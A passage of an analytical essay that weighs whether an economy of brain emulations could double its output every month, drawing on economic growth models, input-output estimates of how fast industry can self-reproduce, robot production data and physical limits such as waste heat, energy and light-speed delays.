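When some kinds of work become much more productive and others don't, the slow kinds take up a growing share of spending and eventually limit how fast the whole economy can grow. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. The effect is the most carefully developed version of Caplan's worry about bottlenecks.

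Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of essential tasks. If some tasks could be done infinitely well, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where *s* is the share of output that currently goes to those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly all the mental work people are paid for, would raise output by only 18%. If machines could do all but 5% of tasks, output would rise less than fourfold, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

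Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. These dates rest on shaky data. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over. They call this step "heroic" and describe their numbers as preliminary.

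In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links of this kind. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is a typical optimist reply. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner.

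Erdil and Besiroglu get much larger gains from nearly the same mathematics. The 18% figure assumes that everyone stays in their current job. If workers replaced by machines move into the remaining tasks, those tasks get done faster and output rises much further. The table shows Erdil and Besiroglu's results for two elasticities and how long each gain would last if output doubled every month.

| Tasks only humans can do | Gain at σ = 0.33 | Lasts | Gain at σ = 0.7 | Lasts |
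|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8-fold | 3 months | 128-fold | 7 months |
| 10% | 32-fold | 5 months | 3,200-fold | 12 months |
| 5% | 89-fold | 6 months | 36,000-fold | 15 months |

They consider 0.7 realistic, partly because studies of the American economy put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from the elasticity between tasks, because firms also respond to prices by switching tasks from people to machines. That switching raises the measured elasticity, so the left-hand gains may be closer to the truth.

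Either way, these are one-off gains. An eightfold rise within eight years would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, but it equals only three months of monthly doubling. Unless emulations could do practically everything, slow tasks would end monthly doubling within about a year.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may never be automated include sitting up with a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Emulations of good negotiators could negotiate, and emulated electricians with good robot bodies could do the wiring. Only the sport, and perhaps some of the care, would need a living human. The objection that some work may never be automated is therefore weaker against emulations than against AI systems that have odd gaps in their abilities. But emulations wouldn't make concrete set faster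 or shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) raises a related objection, that people are the final consumers of everything an economy makes, so output can't grow far beyond what they want to buy. This has some force if the workers are machines that want nothing, but emulations would be customers themselves, and most of them would presumably accept an emulated lawyer or doctor.

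Industry can also grow explosively while measured output doesn't, a distinction that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes. If factories and power stations multiply while spending shifts towards the few things that only humans provide, official growth figures could look modest even as the world changes radically.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Without better technology, an economy of emulations would only make more of the same things. But technology is getting harder to improve. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing steadily.

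Emulations would make it possible to increase research effort much faster than that. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from Bloom's work that, over the long run, each 1% rise in research effort raises productivity by 0.32%. They show that growth accelerates if this figure plus the combined exponent of everything the economy can buy is more than 1. The combined exponent must therefore be above 0.68, which means the fixed factor's share must be below 0.32. Even Hanson's deliberately conservative model meets this condition, with a combined exponent of 0.77.

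In the earlier economy where land takes a 0.1 share, land becomes scarcer when capital grows tenfold, which cuts the return by a fifth. But a tenfold rise in research effort eventually doubles productivity, so the return is about two-thirds higher than before. On these figures, emulated researchers would more than make up for the shortage of land, even though each new idea takes more work than the last.

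The Foundation for American Innovation distrusts any result that depends so much on whether a number is just above or below a threshold. Growth eventually fades if the total is slightly below 1, but output goes to infinity if it is slightly above. The foundation also doubts that 0.32 would hold for vastly more researchers, and expects it to fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough. In one of its examples, a pizzeria invests its profits in better ways of making pizza until people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, which need different ideas.

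The doubt about 0.32 seems to me only partly justified, since Bloom's estimate already reflects decades of rapidly growing research. The bigger problem is timing, because the estimate describes what extra effort achieves over decades. We can't infer from it how much progress would result from doubling the number of scientists every month while their experiments took as long as before.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the Baumol argument to research. If only humans can do some research tasks, those tasks cap total research output, however many AI researchers there are. More capable AI raises the cap, but approaching it requires more efficient AI, which means running more researchers on the same computers. Efficiency therefore has the same role in AI research as population growth has in human research. Emulated scientists could do all the thinking their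 originals do, so the cap would limit them much less. Cheaper hardware would increase their numbers. Smarter researchers would be a further gain, which none of these estimates includes.

### Regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth from AI and rate regulation among the more serious. They still think regulation is unlikely to prevent such growth, meaning a 10% to 33% chance that it would. Their main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints despite export bans, and skilled workers left despite a ban on emigration, until Parliament gave up and repealed the laws. Digital workers would be even more valuable, and as computing got cheaper, governments would have to monitor ever smaller operations.

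This argument would be weaker for emulations at first. A government could easily find anyone running a $600 million computer, and nobody could make an emulation without scanning a brain. Control would become harder once hardware was cheap and a few good scans had leaked, because anyone with the files could make more workers.

A law might also raise the cost of emulations without banning them, for example by requiring a minimum standard of living for each copy or forbidding employers to end short-lived ones. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, doubling the cost of a worker slows growth by 38%. A country with such a law would still grow very fast if emulations were cheap to begin with.

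Some of the other objections hardly apply to emulations. One is that businesses won't use AI they can't trust to do as it is told, but an employer who copied a trusted employee would at least know what she was like. Another is that AI will take over tasks too gradually for growth to jump, whereas emulations could do most of them from the start.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, if AI can do most human work. They rate every objection as unlikely or very unlikely to succeed, but several unlikely obstacles can add up, and they are wary of using growth models so far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Their estimate is for growth of 30% a year, and nothing in their review makes monthly doubling likely.

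### Saving, and the return on capital

All this hardware requires investment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine how automation could reduce the investment it depends on. Part of today's investment comes from workers' savings, and automation may lower wages before it produces enough other income to replace the lost wages. They define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and artificial workers save enough to pay for further automation by themselves. An economy can reach this point even if the latest round of automation lowers total output, provided that enough income shifts to people who save and reinvest it.

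Emulations on subsistence wages would save almost nothing. But much of their pay would go to rent on their hardware, and the hardware's owners could reinvest it, along with income from land and other equipment. They would have to save a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu's 20% saving rate ignores wear and tear, and if hardware and equipment lose 30% of their value each year, the economy has to save about 40% to grow at the same rate. Several East Asian countries have saved that much. Owners who expect to be far richer next year might prefer to spend now, though a very high return would be a strong reason to save.

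Saving more can raise growth only up to a limit. Jones and Tonetti assume that the American economy has capital worth about two and a half years of output, so each dollar of capital produces about 40 cents of output a year. At that rate, the economy could grow by no more than about 40% a year, even if it reinvested all its output.

Doubling every month requires a far higher yield. If owners saved half of all output, the economy would have to produce goods worth as much as all its computers, buildings, power stations and machines every 22 days. The growth models take this yield as an input. Whether an economy could reach it depends on how quickly machines can make more machines.

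## How fast factories, power and hardware can be multiplied

An economy that can copy its workers can still grow only as fast as its equipment can produce more equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the maximum steady growth rate of an economy that reinvests everything it makes and produces goods in the right proportions. This rate is called the self-reproduction rate here.

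Suppose an economy consists of machine shops and power stations. Expanding the shops so that they make an extra $1 of machines a year takes 5 cents' worth of machines and 20 cents' worth of power. Expanding the power stations so that they generate an extra $1 of power a year takes 20 cents' worth of machines and $1.50 worth of power. The shops can therefore repay the machines that go into them in 0.05 years, or 18 days, while the power stations need a year and a half to repay their power. If *m* and *p* are the yearly outputs of machines and power, and both grow at the rate *g*, then:

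*m* = *g* × (0.05*m* + 0.2*p*)

*p* = *g* × (0.2*m* + 1.5*p*)

Only a growth rate of about 0.65 a year, compounded continuously, satisfies both equations with positive outputs. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by this rate, or 12.7 months. With unlimited power, the machine shops could double every 13 days, but in this economy most of the extra shops would stand idle.

Improving the shops would hardly shorten the economy's doubling time. It would fall by less than three hours if the shops needed half as many machines to expand, but to 6.7 months if power stations needed half as much power.

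### A year to double the economy

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, estimates the self-reproduction rate of a real economy from American government data. Its main source is the input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, such as how many dollars of steel go into a dollar of cars. It adds figures for how much equipment each industry owns, how fast that equipment wears out and how much more the industry could produce by running longer hours. It assumes that robots and AI do all the work humans now do and that every industry otherwise keeps its present methods.

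The table gives the resulting doubling times in months. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds another.

| | Present hours | Round the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment takes time to start work | 18 | 14 | 9 |
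| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The author expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, so it would double in about a year if its owners reinvested everything, or in one to two years if they consumed some of the output. The author calls the saving rates in the second case moderate, but they imply reinvesting more than half of the output left after replacing worn-out equipment. By comparison, American private investment today is about 18% of output, including the replacement of worn-out equipment.

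Replacing human labour adds little to the doubling time. The central case assumes a $30,000 robot body that runs almost continuously and does the work of about four people. It also assumes that a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, the figure Erdil and Besiroglu use for a human brain. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, an economy running round the clock would still double in 18 months.

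The result also holds outside the United States. A coarser calculation for other rich countries gives doubling times from about a year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, excluding Ireland and Britain, where the data are unreliable.

### Power, ore and oil

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives payback times for individual industries. An industry's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much of its product as goes into building its equipment, both directly and through suppliers. The whole economy cannot grow faster than 1 divided by the longest payback time.

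| | Payback today (years) | Payback with all-electric industry on solar power (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Electricity | 0.082 | 1.566 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

With solar power, the real economy behaves much like the two-industry example. A solar power system takes about 1.6 years to generate as much electricity as was used to build it, and that alone prevents the economy from doubling in less than 13 months.

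With fossil fuels, no industry takes longer than six weeks to make as much of its own product as went into building it, yet the economy takes seven months to double. A steelworks can soon replace the steel used to build it, but most of its steel has to go to all the other industries that are expanding at the same time. An economy made up of many moderately fast industries can therefore grow slowly, and speeding up just one of them has limited effect. Even if energy were free, doubling would take more than five months.

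Fossil fuels cannot support fast growth for long. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and quadrupling the economy's stock of equipment would use up most of the rest. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. In the first part of the series, an economy doubles every 11 months on fossil fuels at today's extraction costs, every 17 months on nuclear power, and every 18 months running round the clock on solar power and batteries at expected 2030 prices.

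Metals are less of a problem, because aluminium is practically unlimited and can replace copper in most wiring. By one estimate, scarcer metals would barely slow the first few doublings. Copper itself would get harder to extract. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy twice today's size would need about as much copper again as people have mined in all of history. Miners would have to use poorer ore, with 0.37% copper instead of today's 0.5%. At ten times today's size, the ore would contain only about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubled every month would get close to that point in less than four months.

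One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* roughly estimated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Electronics makers rely on gold. They would use less of it as the price rose, but nobody has calculated how far they could cut back.

### Waiting for factories

Materials in a half-built factory produce nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more output it loses during construction. If output doubles every year, a steel beam that spends a year on a building site could have helped to make a second beam in that time.

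The average wait between a material's delivery and the factory's opening is roughly half the construction time, because the last materials arrive just before the factory opens. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. In the input-output model, an average wait of two years for buildings lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 17.

Delays would matter far more if the economy doubled every month. If new machines took an average of three months to start producing, the economy would double three times in the meantime, so each machine would have to be eight times as productive as one that started at once. A six-month wait would require 64 times the productivity. Monthly doubling is therefore possible only if most new plants open within weeks. Hanson expects emulations to assemble buildings quickly from modular units and to accept that these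 buildings won't last as long as ours. But concrete still has to set, and a new chip factory needs a long period of adjustment before most of its chips work.

The economy would also have to change what it makes. Machinery is about 1% of American output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would rise from 5% to 20%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift on the condition that no one's consumption falls. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity and other utilities grow more slowly. If half of output goes into investment and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Dismantling surplus offices and shops for materials saves a few months at most.

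### Old methods for an economy with cheap labour

Factories use a lot of machinery today because workers are expensive. If labour were nearly free, some older methods would be better. A steel mill from 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one, but less equipment per tonne of steel. If labour had cost nothing, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017.

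The third part of the series estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow using only current or past production methods. For each of 97 products, from aluminium to machinery, the model uses the cheapest method from five sets of tables dated between 1947 and 2017. It also removes things that firms need only because they employ people, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, and replaces some durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Less durable equipment makes sense when growth is this fast, because an economy that doubled every year would be about a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wore out.

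The central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The savings from removing offices and similar overheads are fairly secure, but the author is less sure how lightly firms could build their equipment. The estimate assumes that owners reinvest everything. If they saved only a little over half, as in the table above, doubling would take roughly seven to fifteen months.

### How quickly robots could multiply

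A much simpler calculation in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its writers describe as rough, gives a similar answer. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings (the note misprints both figures as billions). At that rate, manufacturing takes about two years to produce as much value as its equipment and buildings are worth. Round-the-clock work and better management would cut this to about a year. A second calculation starts from how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. It gives five months at first, but the extra cost of building new factories quickly raises this to about a year.

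Forethought places this estimate in the second of three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers and raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms and two from office staff moving to manual jobs. Emulations could also direct human workers, and would push many human office staff into manual jobs by replacing them. But the factor of three looks too high. It assumes that average firms can catch up with the best, whereas the input-output series assumes that better management can close only about a third of the gap between factories, because much of the gap comes from location, pricing and measurement errors.

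In the last stage, very small machines build almost anything and double in days or weeks. The support for this comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Rats are good evidence that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but they don't also have to build power stations.

Between those stages, growth would speed up as robot makers gained experience. Forethought estimates that the stock of robots would double one to five times for each doubling of the growth rate, and puts the figure for the whole economy at three. At three, growth would go from doubling every year to doubling every month in about four years, after a 1,700-fold increase in robots. At five, it would take six and a half years and a 250,000-fold increase. This is the best argument for eventually reaching Hanson's pace, but it assumes that factories, mines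 and power stations improve as readily as robots do. Forethought warns that any equipment that improves more slowly could hold back the rest.

Robot production is still small. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because it started from such a low base. Manufacturers make 570,000 robotic arms a year, and that number doubles about every eight years.

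Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand for them surged at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gear units that lower a motor's speed to increase the force it applies to a joint. If robot makers bought the entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that output could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. If each robot did the work of four people, 10 million robots would add the labour of 40 million workers. At that rate, adding the labour of a billion workers would take 25 years.

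This estimate assumes that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't yet help to build more robots, so it applies better to the first few years than to the eventual pace. The report's wartime cases are still informative. America's output of synthetic rubber grew by a factor of 4.65 a year in the Second World War, the fastest growth among the report's main examples. Even at that rate, output took about five months to double. Rubber makers could also draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which an entire economy can't do.

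In 1981, the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million plant where robots made other robots with very little human help, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying machinery. Fanuc expected $70 million of output in the first year, which suggests that the plant could pay for a copy of itself in under seven months. But that output included the value of motors, metal and electronics from suppliers, and those suppliers would also have had to expand to support a second plant.

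### Testing monthly doubling

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson forecasts that an economy of emulations would double every few weeks. He bases this partly on past jumps in growth rates and partly on how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods.

A doubling time of a few weeks is about right for some industries taken separately. By the payback times above, machine shops with unlimited supplies could double every 13 days, and machine-tool makers every 20. But mass is a poor measure of what a factory needs. A workshop that makes its own weight in metal parts within three weeks has not made its building, the mine that supplies its ore or the power station that powers it. It also needs control chips, which weigh only a few grams but require a separate industry to make.

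Doubling every month requires a continuous growth rate of about 8.3 a year. With delays and higher mining costs included, the input-output study's rate for an economy running round the clock is 0.59 a year, 14 times too slow. Even the improved methods, at 1 to 2 a year, are four to eight times too slow, and all these rates assume that nobody consumes anything beyond what production requires. Hanson seems right that labour would stop being the main constraint, since the cost of robots and computers slows growth in the study by only 7%. But the other machines take much longer to reproduce than his forecast allows.

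### What emulations would need

In a comment under Caplan's review on Econlib, Elias Hakansson argued that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection, and that doubling these every month seemed perfectly reasonable. His list is fair for office work, but how quickly firms could expand each item depends on how much of it an emulation uses.

In the input-output study, an 8-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre's building, cooling, network and power supply. It draws about 12 kilowatts and can run 30 minds continuously, so each mind needs about $14,000 of equipment and 0.4 kilowatts. An emulation running on 20,000 such chips, as in the LessWrong memo, would need about $1 billion of equipment and 30 megawatts. A 300-megawatt data centre could run 750,000 minds on the first estimate, or ten emulations on the second.

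According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, hundreds of planned American data centres will draw more than 300 megawatts each, and construction often takes two or three years. In an economy of early emulations, computing would therefore expand slowly and hold back other industries. If emulation later became thousands of times cheaper, the main limits would be electricity, metals, machinery and construction, as in any automated economy.

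The study probably makes chips look too easy to multiply. Its payback time for computing is about ten days because making computers takes little computing, and this figure doesn't include the time needed to build a chip factory. The tables also lack separate figures for chip factories' equipment, so the study uses the average for all electronics makers, although an advanced chip plant needs much more expensive equipment than a factory that assembles radios. This hardly matters when data centres make up 0.5% of output, as they do in the study's fastest-growing mix, but an economy of emulations might devote far more of its output to them.

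Cooling would also need a lot of equipment. Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of an emulation city, and emulations to spend roughly as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. Pipes, pumps and heat exchangers are ordinary industrial products, so factories could probably multiply them about as fast as other machinery, at least until the city reached physical limits on removing heat.

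Most emulations would work in virtual offices, but digging ore and pouring concrete would still require physical bodies. A robot body could work nearly all day, with different emulations taking turns to control it. At today's wage of about $30 an hour, it would do work worth $260,000 a year, so a $30,000 body would pay for itself in six weeks. Later bodies would take much longer to pay for themselves, once copying emulations had driven wages down towards the cost of running one.

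### Methods nobody uses yet

Input-output tables describe production methods that people have used, so they are a good guide to how fast an automated economy could grow at first. But better technology might allow faster growth than the tables imply.

Humanoid robots may be a poor way to automate a factory, because they suit workplaces designed for people. *Toward deep automation* argues that if a product takes 1,000 separate motions to make, a line of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion, can do at least as much work as 1,000 general-purpose robots. A factory built this way might need much less equipment for the same output, but no existing table would show how much less.

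Solar power could improve even more. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a design for a plastic solar sheet that machines would unroll on the ground and replace after a year. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. The sheets would take about ten days, including the energy used to make batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line. Even after counting the factories that make this equipment, electricity supply could double every ten days to a month.

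Nobody has built such a system. Its solar cells are not yet in large-scale production, and a catalyst in its batteries would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. If the system worked, electricity would no longer rule out monthly doubling. The economy would still need chips, robots and vehicles. Their supply chains are much longer, and the author finds it harder to work out from basic principles how fast those could grow.

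## What physics allows: energy, heat, distance and speed

Plastic solar sheets and faster factories might one day bring doubling times down towards a month, but physics would still limit how large the economy could become and how fast things in it could happen. An economy that already used all the sunlight reaching Earth couldn't double its use again. Growth also wouldn't shorten the delay that the speed of light imposes on messages between London and Tokyo.

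### How many doublings the planet has room for

The world used just over 600 exajoules of energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, which is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight* gives the average sunlight at the top of the atmosphere as about 340 watts per square metre. Over Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that comes to about 173,000 terawatts, or 9,100 times what people use. If energy use rises in step with output, the economy can double about 13 times, a factor of 8,192, before it needs all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

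*Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* compares 23 terawatts of heat from human activity with 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. The heat could double about 12 times before it matched the sunlight. An error of a factor of two in either figure would move this limit by only one doubling, so better data would hardly change it.

Heat would become a problem sooner. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and heat from sources such as nuclear power adds to what Earth receives from the Sun. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts this waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre today, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added. Six doublings of waste heat would make the two about equal. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) cites climate models in which 10%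 to 21% more sunlight would cause a runaway greenhouse, with the surface about as hot as boiling water. Waste heat would have the same effect after nine or ten doublings from today's level.

The table shows how soon energy use would reach each level. Its last row uses the physicist Tom Murphy's figures, as cited in *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017).

| Level reached | Doublings of energy use | Doubling monthly | Doubling yearly | Doubling every 15 years |
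|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat matches today's greenhouse effect from human emissions | 6 | 6 months | 6 years | 90 years |
| Waste heat causes a runaway greenhouse | about 10 | 10 months | 10 years | 150 years |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 13 months | 13 years | 195 years |
| The Sun's entire output | 45 | under 4 years | 45 years | 675 years |

Solar power adds less heat, because the sunlight would have arrived anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's model, panels warm the planet only because they are darker than what they cover. Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, so panels that reflected 10% would add heat equal to 20% of the sunlight that fell on them. But today's solar cells turn only about 20% of that sunlight into electricity, so they would add about as much heat as they delivered in power. Covering the whole planet with such panels would raise the sunlight it absorbs by 29%,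 more than enough to cause a runaway greenhouse effect in the models that Abbot and Malani cite.

Humans couldn't survive on a planet too hot for crops, though emulations might. Human owners would therefore want to stop growth on Earth well before the thirteenth doubling, or move industry into space. Abbot and Malani point out that moving industry would remove the waste-heat problem, but at monthly doubling there would be less than a year to do it.

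### Getting more output from the same energy

Output has grown faster than energy use. Abbot and Malani find that from 1965 to 2020 energy use grew by 2.07% a year and output by about 3.3%, so output doubled about 1.6 times for each doubling of energy use. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* gives similar figures over a longer period, with energy use rising sixfold and output fourteenfold since the Statistical Review first appeared. If this pattern held, 13 doublings of energy use would allow 19 to 21 doublings of output. An economy that doubled every month would then reach the limit after about 20 months instead of 13.

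The pattern might not hold if the economy doubled every month. Output per unit of energy rose by about 1.2% a year, and 20 months at that pace would add only 2%. But emulated engineers could redesign equipment much faster, and better designs would spread quickly because most equipment would be only months old. No one knows whether efficiency could rise fast enough.

At ordinary growth rates, growth in Abbot and Malani's model reaches the heat limit in under 200 years or never, depending on a small difference in how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A faster-growing workforce can postpone the limit, because more workers have more ideas. An emulation workforce would grow much faster still, but if the economy doubled every month, even a thousandfold improvement in output per unit of energy would allow only ten more months of growth.

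In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two of calendar time. That is about as long as Earth's energy could support monthly doubling.

### Ten thousand years of growth

Hanson has also argued that growth cannot continue forever even at today's rate. In *Limits To Growth*, on Overcoming Bias, he calculates that doubling every 15 years for ten thousand years would multiply output by 10^200. Our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Vinding calculates that three thousand years of such growth would already require one person per atom. An economy that doubled every month would grow as much in 56 years as ours would in ten thousand years at today's rate.

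Spreading into space would not keep growth exponential. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, point out that the matter within reach can grow at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light. After a thousand years of expansion at light speed, the volume within reach would take another 260 years to double, and after ten thousand years another 2,600. They consider emulations, which would need less space and live faster than humans. Emulations would produce more from each kilogram of matter, but new matter would still arrive at the same rate.

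Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He asked why everyone couldn't eventually rule a simulated utopia if people accept virtual goods as good substitutes for real ones. Murphy, quoted by UC San Diego, gives part of the answer when he notes that someone has to build and power the computers. But Caplan is right that people can arrange the same atoms and energy in more valuable ways, which is partly how the economy has long grown.

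Hanson replied by asking how much a person could value anything. Suppose someone at subsistence values income by its square root, so that four times the income is worth twice as much to her. She can either take today's average income, which is 20 times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice for an income of 10^140 times subsistence, which she receives only if every die comes up 1. By this rule, she should choose the dice. Hanson doubts that any experience, even playing god in a simulation, could be worth such a gamble to a human.

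In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky imagines every atom in the galaxy as a person having a perfect year, in which each second is worth as much as the world now produces in a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would pass that level in a little over 9,000 years. He grants that some unknown form of life might value its experiences still more highly, but he thinks anyone who learned to create such value would quickly get close to the maximum, so growth would come in a burst and then stop.

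These arguments are not proofs. A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Karnofsky's earlier essay *This Can't Go On* repeats two objections that the philosopher Toby Ord made in 2009: physicists only conjecture that a region of space has finitely many distinguishable states, and a finite limit could still be far higher than Hanson supposes. Karnofsky accepts that the comparison with atoms is an aid to intuition. The comparison is a strong reason to think that exponential growth is temporary, but it doesn't rule out a few dozen very fast doublings first.

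### The energy a mind needs

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. If an emulation needs 10^15 operations a second and each erases one bit, the minimum power is about three millionths of a watt.

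The hardware in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses about 400 watts per mind, some 140 million times the theoretical minimum if each operation erases one bit. In principle, efficiency gains could therefore let the number of minds double 27 times without using more energy, or double 17 times if each operation erased a thousand bits. Steelmaking has no comparable room for improvement, so an economy near its energy limit might keep adding minds long after its steel output had stopped growing.

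Computers could go below Landauer's minimum by not erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo each step. It works out an answer, copies it into blank memory and then runs backwards, which returns its working memory to the original state. The intermediate steps require no erasure, but the answer still takes up memory, and reusing that memory means erasing the answer.

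A reversible computer still loses energy to something like friction, but it loses less per operation when it runs slowly, just as the same stroke of a hand through water takes less effort at half the speed. Halving the computer's speed roughly halves the energy per operation. Each processor then does half as much work per second on about a quarter of the power, so two slow processors can replace one fast one and use about half the power.

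The drawback is having to pay for two processors. Let *h* be the hourly rent of a processor, *f* the number of operations it does in an hour and *e* × *f* the cost of energy and cooling for each operation. The total cost of an operation is:

*h*/*f* + *e* × *f*

The cost of running an emulation is lowest when hardware costs as much as energy and cooling, which fits Hanson's expectation that emulations will spend about equally on the two. This lowest cost is 2 × √(*h* × *e*), so the price of hardware has to fall to a quarter to halve the cost of running a mind. Growth models that include only the price of hardware would therefore be too optimistic about emulations on reversible computers.

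Reversing is also awkward for emulations that talk to each other. An emulation can't simply run backwards past the moment it sent a message while the recipient still has that message. Hanson expects emulations to agree on a period within which they reverse their messages.

### A 7-millimetre worker

In his 1994 article, Hanson imagines an emulation with a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall. Its limbs would be about 260 times shorter than ours, so they could move back and forth 260 times as often at the same speed. The body could therefore keep up with a mind running at about 260 times human speed. The emulation's brain would fit inside its head and use about 16 watts.

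The example assumes that a mind at human speed needs 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. It also assumes tiny mechanical computers of a kind the engineer Eric Drexler has designed but nobody has built. At 16 watts, each instruction would use about 6 × 10^−17 joules. This is about 1/6,500 of what the hardware in *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses, but still 20,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

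Removing the heat would be difficult. A body of that size has about a quarter of a square centimetre of skin. If it could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would have to reach about 1,500 °C. Hanson suggests that these emulations would glow in air or live underwater to keep cool, though the water touching them would probably boil. He adds that larger, slower bodies with reversible computers could run much cooler.

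He thinks billions of these emulations could live in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. Each billion would draw 16 gigawatts, about as much as fifty 300-megawatt data centres.

A whole city has the same difficulty, because its volume grows faster than its surface as it gets bigger. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's solution is a network of branching pipes that bring in a slurry of ice and water and take out water close to boiling. A slurry that is half ice absorbs nearly 600 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts and warms, so a 300-megawatt data centre would need about half a tonne of it every second. The hardware at the hot end would have to work at nearly 100 °C.

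### Why fast minds crowd together

Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, which an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as one second. A reply from the far side of the Earth would take at least two subjective minutes, too long for normal conversation.

Hanson reckons that emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals take no longer than their reaction times, so at a speed-up of 1,000 they have to be within 15 kilometres of each other. At that distance, a message and its reply travelling at light speed take a tenth of a subjective second. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of light speed (Sandberg, 2018, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*), which reduces the distance to about 10 kilometres. At a speed-up of a million, the limit would be 15 metres even at light speed.

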